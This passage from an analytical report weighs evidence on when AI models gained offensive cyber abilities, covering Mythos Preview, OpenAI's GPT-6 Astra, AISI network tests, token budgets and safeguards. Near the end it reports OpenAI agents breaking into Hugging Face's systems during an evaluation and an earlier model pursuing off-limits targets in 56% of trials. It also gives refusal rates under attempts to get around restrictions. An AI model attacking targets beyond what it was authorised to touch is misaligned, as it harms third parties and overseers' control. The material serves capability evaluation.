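| Crashes at grades 1 and 2 | 150–175 at grade 1, about 100 at grade 2 | 595 |
| Crashes at grade 5 | 0 | 10 |

Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed gives the best evidence for crediting the model, because the harness can't have caused the difference. Anthropic had been using this approach since before Mythos Preview, so any tuning probably favoured the older models. The gap in Firefox exploits is also far too large to be explained by random variation between runs.

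The comparison has some weaknesses. Anthropic ran both models, and Carlini and colleagues don't give the token budgets or the exact number of Firefox attempts. The Firefox test also left out the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have to get past. The comparison covers crashes and exploits, not the search for unknown flaws that made the headlines. Nobody has published results for Opus 4.6 from an equivalent thousand runs on OpenBSD.

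### AISLE's reply

AISLE has run its own system for finding and fixing flaws since mid-2025. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that competitors can't easily copy the system around the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight cheap models, most of them with public weights, on code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Each model got the relevant function and some background in a single prompt, with no tools.

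All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Another partly explained it, and the other six missed essential steps. One of those six assessed the FreeBSD flaw well but described the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort concluded that no single model was best at security and that much of the analysis was already widely available. He said he hadn't shown small models finding or exploiting these flaws on their own. He also didn't report results for Mythos Preview on his tests, so the tests can't show how far ahead of the small models it was.

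AISLE and Anthropic each interpret the evidence in a way that favours what they sell. AISLE sells the kind of system that Fort says matters most, and its later article *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* uses the same test to promote specialised products. Anthropic sells the model, but it also launched a code-scanning product, Claude Security, and later opened Glasswing to security teams through three tiers of access (Anthropic, 2026).

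### Five stages of the work

Fort divides security research into stages that may need quite different abilities. A slightly different division makes it easier to see what each company tested:

| Stage | Anthropic, April 2026 | AISLE, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | People chose the projects and the model ranked the files; no comparison with an older model | Not tested, because Fort supplied the function |
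| Recognising a flaw | Part of the full search, with no separate score | 8 of 8 models on FreeBSD, mixed results on OpenBSD |
| Rejecting false alarms | A final check by the model, plus an expert review of 198 reports | Tested after publication, with poor results for most models |
| Proving the flaw is real | The model ran the program and made it crash | Not tested |
| Building an exploit | 181 successes against 2 | Models described an approach but built nothing |

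AISLE's main result concerns the second stage, while Anthropic's largest measured gain is in the fifth, so they can both be right. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* similarly said that the replications challenged the model's exclusivity but not its overall performance.

### When someone has already chosen the code

Supplying the function removes most of the search and suggests that there is something to find. Some of Fort's prompts also hinted at the kind of behaviour to consider. Such hints can greatly affect results, as one added sentence did in the Naptime tests.

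Fort replies that a well-designed harness would narrow the search to small pieces of code anyway. That is reasonable, but a harness that isn't given the flaw's location has to examine all the other pieces too, so the models' performance on code without flaws matters as much as their performance on code with them.

The security company Semgrep made the task somewhat harder by supplying whole files. In *Needles and haystacks*, it asked five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to find the vulnerability in a file, with eight attempts each. None gave a fully correct account of the OpenBSD flaw. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function in all eight attempts, but only once as its main finding. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this test as evidence that people were overstating what AISLE's study had shown.

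A better harness changed the result. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. According to *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, a summary of that work, a planning step split files into chunks, and the model examined each chunk while consulting the rest of the project. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in three out of three runs, and Opus 4.6 did the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

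So Opus 4.6 went from no fully correct answers in eight attempts to three out of three. The two companies may have graded answers differently, but a gap this large is unlikely to be luck. The result supports AISLE's view that the system matters. It also shows that an existing model could recognise the subtlest flaw Anthropic published once someone had picked the file. The latent date for that stage is therefore no later than February 2026. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports another replication, in which the security researcher Niels Provos used Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in his own harness.

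Vidoc's tests still started from flaws that Anthropic had already announced. Choosing which of thousands of files to examine is a different task, and no published test compares Mythos Preview with an older model on that task alone.

### Counting false alarms

Fort first tested models on only the flawed version of the FreeBSD code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly. After a reader pointed this out, he added the repaired function and ran six models three times on each version. They identified the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was correct in all six of its runs.

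Even that result is weak, because a model that raises false alarms 60% of the time would still get three out of three right about 6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120b also failed another of Fort's tests, a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't.

False alarms matter because flaws are rare. If a share *p* of the functions in a project have a serious flaw, and a model flags a share *s* of the flawed functions and a share *f* of the sound ones, then the share of its reports that are correct is

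*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and ten are flawed. A model that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the sound functions will produce about 500 false reports, so only about 2% of its reports will be correct. For half of the reports to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Fort's models raised false alarms in two-thirds of the runs on repaired code. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since repaired code closely resembles flawed code, but it would have to be several hundred times lower to reach 0.1%.

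This weakens Fort's suggestion that many cheap models searching everywhere could beat one expensive model. That would work only if something else removed the false alarms, which Fort says is the purpose of the surrounding system. For memory errors, a harness can do this by running the program with an error detector, as Naptime did in 2024. Anthropic's harness used the same method, and Carlini and colleagues said it had produced no false positives in their work on FFmpeg, a video library.

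But Opus 4.6 could already do this. Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that the older model found, and all of them were genuine. Mythos Preview could not improve on that record for memory errors in Firefox. Carlini and colleagues gave no false alarm rate for flaws that, unlike memory errors, don't produce an obvious crash, such as a login check that someone can bypass.

### What happened when reports reached maintainers

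The most favourable evidence from a maintainer comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview identified 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, though it bases ratings on the type of error and doesn't usually build an exploit to check.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the 271 flaws are over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. The Firefox 148 flaws seem to have come from Anthropic's own search, and Mozilla built its pipeline only after fixing them. Mozilla started small with Opus 4.6, tuned the prompts, and then ran many searches in parallel. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, the harness and the number of runs had changed as well as the model, so the two counts aren't a same-harness comparison.

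Mozilla credits both better models and much better techniques for using them. Its early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced too many false alarms to be useful, and it says that harnesses able to create and run test cases "completely changed this". It also says each new model improves every part of the pipeline. Mozilla still relies on its staff and automated signals to choose which files and functions to search.

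In April Mozilla fixed roughly 37 more bugs that Mythos Preview had found, and about as many that other models had found in the same pipeline. In total, Mythos Preview appears to lead by about eight to one, but Mozilla doesn't report how many runs each model had, and it probably gave most of them to the newest one.

The results for curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, were much less dramatic. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, describes a report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. He and his colleagues accepted one, with low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives.

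Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than the AI tools he had used before, including AISLE's, and called the hype "primarily marketing". Those earlier tools had led to two or three hundred bug fixes, though he acknowledges that they had the easier bugs to find because they ran first. The curl scan also worked differently from Anthropic's main harness. Somebody else ran it for Stenberg, and according to its notes, the model checked its findings by rereading the source code. The notes don't mention running curl. The scan is therefore a fair test of what curl received, though it can't show much about what Mythos Preview can prove when it runs the program.

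Anthropic's larger scan of open-source projects gives better evidence about false alarms. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. In April, the experts had given the same severity rating as the model on 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, and Carlini and colleagues had used this to estimate the severity of the rest. The larger review suggests the estimate was too high.

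Maintainers were stricter still about severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Of 26,153 total findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Garrity notes that Anthropic's own dashboard shows 421 fixes. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

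Human review limits how many reports Anthropic can send, and most of those it had sent were still open, so the small number of fixes doesn't mean that the other findings were false. But the withdrawals and severity ratings suggest that deciding which findings matter remained a weak point. The ledger also includes findings from Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

A newer result from curl shows the same weakness. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. About 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the result is only indirect evidence about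 Mythos Preview.

### Comparisons with other models

Outside tests of how well models find flaws don't rank them consistently. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that XBOW, a penetration-testing company, found Mythos Preview extremely powerful for auditing source code but less so for validating exploits. XBOW also said the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. Companies testing such models consistently got the best results when experienced researchers worked alongside the models.

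In May, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the two models performed comparably. GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions that sceptics make a similar argument from a range of security benchmarks.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* later ranked Mythos 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws found. The test covered only one kind of flaw, in which a program lets a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier. An older Claude model found 69% more of these flaws than Mythos, with equal precision. But Semgrep ran Mythos inside Claude Security, which looks for many kinds of flaw, and graded its answers with a different method. Semgrep also sells a competing harness.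 The result is a reason to doubt that Mythos leads on every kind of flaw, but it is weak evidence about the model apart from the product.

The results for building exploits are much clearer. Two benchmarks that appeared in May give the model the flaw instead of requiring it to find one. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Anthropic.

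ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each model gets up to 300 turns in the same harness, and software checks the result. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in that harness, which it did with 21 of the 41. In a proprietary harness, another model did so with two flaws, which suggests that better software also helps with this stage, though the effect was much smaller than the gap between the models.

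ExploitGym has 898 repaired flaws and a two-hour limit. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both ran in Claude Code with the same prompts. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, counting only exploits that used the intended flaw. Some protective features were switched off, so these counts don't show how often an attack would work on a well-defended system. The difference between the models is still informative because the same features were off for both.

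Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and contributed to ExploitGym. The outside researchers who built ExploitBench checked the transcripts and results, so the ExploitBench evidence is stronger than Anthropic's April figures alone.

### The stage that can be dated

Building exploits without human guidance is the only stage with a good case for dating to Mythos Preview. The date doesn't depend much on the threshold. Any threshold from 5% to 50% of the flaws on ExploitBench separates Mythos Preview from every other model in the common harness, and any from 2% to 17% on ExploitGym separates it from Opus 4.6. Anthropic demonstrated the ability on 7 April 2026, after about a month of testing, though at first only its partners could use the model.

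The phrase "without human guidance" matters because an outside company had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with a person's help, as Carlini and colleagues mention. If a harness could supply that help automatically, the latent date might move back to February. Nobody has published a serious attempt to automate this help across many flaws, and the ExploitBench results suggest that it would be difficult.

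The other stages began earlier or have no clear date. Big Sleep had found and demonstrated a real flaw in 2024, and AISLE says outsiders had validated more than 180 of its system's discoveries by April 2026. Opus 4.6 could recognise the published OpenBSD flaw in a suitable harness and reliably prove memory errors. Mythos Preview produced two to four times as many crashes as Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests, depending on how the grades overlap, which is a large improvement in a skill that older models already had.

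To learn how much the model and the harness each contribute to choosing where to look, researchers would need to run Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and a small open model in both Anthropic's harness and AISLE's, searching whole projects with nobody selecting the files. Each combination would need the same budget, and the researchers would have to count false reports as well as real flaws. Until someone runs this experiment, the credit for finding most of these vulnerabilities belongs to particular pairings of model and harness, and in Firefox's case also to the people who decided where to search.

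## Cyber thresholds declared by OpenAI and measured by the UK AI Security Institute

The argument over Mythos Preview was about which parts of hacking a model could do. Before each release, OpenAI has to decide more broadly whether a model's overall cyber ability calls for stronger precautions. It has defined levels of ability for this purpose and announces when it thinks a model may have reached one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures how far they get through a simulated attack. Both OpenAI's announcements and AISI's tests provide dates, but OpenAI's dates partly reflect its own decisions.

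### High and Critical

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework's two upper levels for cybersecurity are High and Critical. According to The Machine Herald (2026), a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

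A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither definition includes a score, so OpenAI has to judge what its test results imply. VentureBeat lists three tests in the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex: capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench (attacks on known flaws in web applications) and a simulated network called Cyber Range. For the capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI had given GPT-5 a plain harness and 12 attempts at each.

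Scores on the capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. GPT-5.2-Codex scored even higher, and OpenAI attributed its result to compaction. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use compaction, so both a better model and better context management may have contributed to the 49-point rise. Testing GPT-5 with compaction would help to separate the two effects.

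OpenAI called GPT-5.2-Codex "very capable" in cybersecurity but placed it below High. Its later announcements changed the level in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, because OpenAI can't rule it out |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra | Critical can't be ruled out |
| 18 August | GPT-6 Astra | Preliminary evidence that it may meet Critical |
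| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Meets Critical |

### What a precautionary label dates

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The evidence clearly supports dating OpenAI's decision to take precautions to this release, but not the capability Altman claimed.

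The two can be far apart. Once a model passes every test that might have shown it to be below a level, the developer can't rule that level out. According to OwnYourAI's account of the system card, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three cyber tests. If so, 5 February is roughly when the tests stopped being hard enough to rule out High. OpenAI might have kept the next model or two below High if its tests had been harder, or applied the label to GPT-5.2-Codex if its harness had been better.

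A chart of capability milestones shouldn't show 5 February as the day a model became able to automate attacks. This isn't a criticism of the policy, since a developer that waits for proof may release a dangerous model in the meantime.

The evidence for Astra is stronger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had reached its conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, said definitely that Astra met the threshold.

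Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of repaired browser flaws. Mythos Preview had gained full control in 21 of 41 cases on the same set. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a similar test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on that test and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during this test.

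In assessments led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. In the browser, it combined the flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the machine when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control.

These results are directly relevant to the first condition for Critical, though OpenAI still had to judge that success against a few systems implied success against "many". Its announcement doesn't identify the harness or describe how much the experts did. OpenAI's summary of the threshold includes the phrase "with the right tools and access", so the claim and its date apply to an agent with suitable software.

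An outside test supports the claim of a large improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, using challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

"First at Critical" means the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. Five months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and browsers, but nobody has published an assessment of that model against OpenAI's definition. The latent date for the same ability could therefore be April or earlier.

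### A simulated network with 32 steps

AISI's main test of a whole attack is The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. Along the way, it must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move from one machine to another and work out how some of the software operates. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

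The harness is a standard ReAct loop with Kali Linux's security tools and some others. It compacts the history so that a run can continue for up to 100 million tokens. AISI uses much the same simple harness for every model, so differences in results are good evidence of differences between the models, at least in that kind of harness.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack, in April 2026. A month later, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the model's weights):

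| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |

The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint had never finished it. AISI points out that a notable improvement doesn't always require a new release. This complicates dating milestones to releases, because "Mythos Preview" refers to at least two sets of weights. If the milestone is finishing the first network in more than half of attempts, only the later set reached it.

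The network has no defenders, and the test does not penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. OpenAI's Critical level is about well-defended targets, so finishing The Last Ones does not show whether a model has reached that level.

### How many attempts?

If an agent has the same chance *p* of finishing in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of finishing at least once in *n* attempts is

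1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent with a 10% chance per attempt will finish at least once in ten attempts with a probability of 65%. Whether a model becomes "the first to finish" therefore depends a good deal on how many times somebody runs it:

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

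AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each at the full budget, but gave Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex only five each. An older model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all five 59% of the time, so the older models' failures are fairly weak evidence about the latent date.

Even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26% (a one-sided 95% limit). Counting only complete attacks, the difference between 3 of 10 and 0 of 10 could easily be luck (p = 0.21 on a standard exact test). The rise from 3 to 6 between the two checkpoints could also be luck. The gap between 6 of 10 and Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 is harder to explain by luck (p = 0.01).

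The average number of steps uses more of the data, because a run that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. A six-step lead makes it more plausible that the April checkpoint was better than Opus 4.6. The claim that it was the first model to finish is much less secure than the claim that it was better.

On a benchmark with many tasks, extra attempts often help less than the formula suggests. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% within four. It must solve some tasks reliably and almost always fail at others. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it had some chance of solving almost every task.

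Whether repeated attempts should count depends on the situation. In a laboratory, the agent can start again on a fresh network, but a real attacker may get only one try because a failed break-in can alert the defenders.

### Token budgets and the dates of older models

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts at 10 million tokens each would therefore have produced no complete attacks, although they would have used as many tokens as one attempt at 100 million. AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only up to 10 million tokens, so their results can't show whether either model would have finished in a longer run.

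For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular tested models from November 2025 and earlier on smaller, self-contained problems. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

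A larger budget can change which model gets credit for a milestone. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model gains 3 points per doubling and a new one gains 7. Going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is about 4.3 doublings:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 33% |
| New model | 30% | 60% |

With the small budget, the new model is the first to reach a 30% threshold, and neither model reaches 50%. With the large budget, the old model already reaches 30%, and the new model reaches 50%. Raising the budget makes some milestone dates earlier, but it also widens the gap between the models. Comparing the old model at 2.5 million with the new one at 50 million would exaggerate the progress, because the old model could gain 13 of the 40 points from the larger budget alone.

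McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues looked for the point at which extra tokens stop helping (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). On 71 self-contained cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, so it probably wouldn't have finished in the same harness even with a larger token budget. GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens. One of them might have finished with several times as many, which would move the latent date back to February 2026 or even November 2025.

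Such budgets are affordable. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs on the smaller tasks cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when runs are too short to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

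The effect is weaker in some other kinds of work. McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro by nearly doubling the largest commonly used budget, from 16 to 30 million tokens. METR similarly found that Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when it had four times as many tokens. Budgets for coding tests were already large, and an agent that has found a plausible fix may stop improving it.

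*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, also complicates AISI's finding. In its data, performance eventually levelled off for models from every release period. The largest token budget that still improved performance grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Newer models can gain more in total if they keep improving at about the same rate over more tokens.

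### A jump or a steeper slope?

AISI also measures time horizons on its self-contained cyber tasks, at a success rate of 80% and with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is 5.9-fold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

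A rough calculation indicates by how much. Mythos Preview came out a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes would have grown to

16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes

AISI later estimated the frontier at roughly two hours with the same budget, about three times as long. That would be about seven months ahead of the trend, or less if Sonnet 4.5 was already below it.

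The true excess could be larger, because the tasks are too easy to measure it. Mythos Preview always solved all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and all six when AISI removed the token limit. AISI has only a few human timings for those tasks, and the longest is 12 hours. It keeps the token limit small partly to keep success rates low enough to measure.

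If the two models reflect a one-off jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. If progress has sped up, the gap between new models and the old trend should keep growing. Two models from the same spring aren't enough to tell which happened, and AISI leaves the question open.

Evidence from later models is mixed. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks, as one would expect after a jump. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in September looks more like continued rapid progress. But those results come from other tests, and a model that already scores near the maximum has little room to improve.

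The slope of AISI's trend also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, it is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At the larger budget, the frontier's time horizon is about 14 hours, but this estimate is extrapolated because every task in the set is shorter than that.

The results seem more likely to reflect a faster rate of progress than a leap by one exceptional model. AISI had already shortened its estimate before either model appeared, and models from two competing companies exceeded the new trend within weeks of each other. Showing that the faster rate has lasted would require testing a few more models on longer tasks.

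### The same weights with different safeguards

The measurements described so far depend on the model, the harness and the budget. Scores on cyber tasks also depend on the safeguards, which may block a request or stop a run. In the notation of the first section, the score becomes *S*(*m*, *h*, *b*, *g*), where *g* is the safeguards in force.

OpenAI's results for Astra are for the version available through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, rather than the default product. At launch, OpenAI planned to give advanced cyber access only to a small group of testers and to extend it later through Daybreak Blue. A customer with an ordinary account can therefore get much less help with hacking from GPT-6 Astra than the Critical label suggests.

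Astra's safeguards are partly in the model and partly in separate software. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, which changed its weights. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers that examine the model's activity and can stop it. These classifiers are more like part of a harness, except that the customer can't remove them.

The safeguards can also affect results unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks. A user in ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. An outside researcher who tests Astra through the API could record such a stop as a model failure.

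The appropriate version depends on the risk. For theft of the weights, or a model acting without authorisation inside the company, the relevant score is with the outer safeguards switched off. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. In a later test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards pursued off-limits targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

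The relevant score for misuse by customers is how the shipped product performs when someone tries to get around its restrictions. On OpenAI's set of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If ten attempts on Astra each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the classifiers and account monitoring might catch an attacker who got past a refusal.

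The 1 September date therefore applies to Astra with advanced cyber access and suitable tools. OpenAI hasn't claimed that the default product crossed the threshold.
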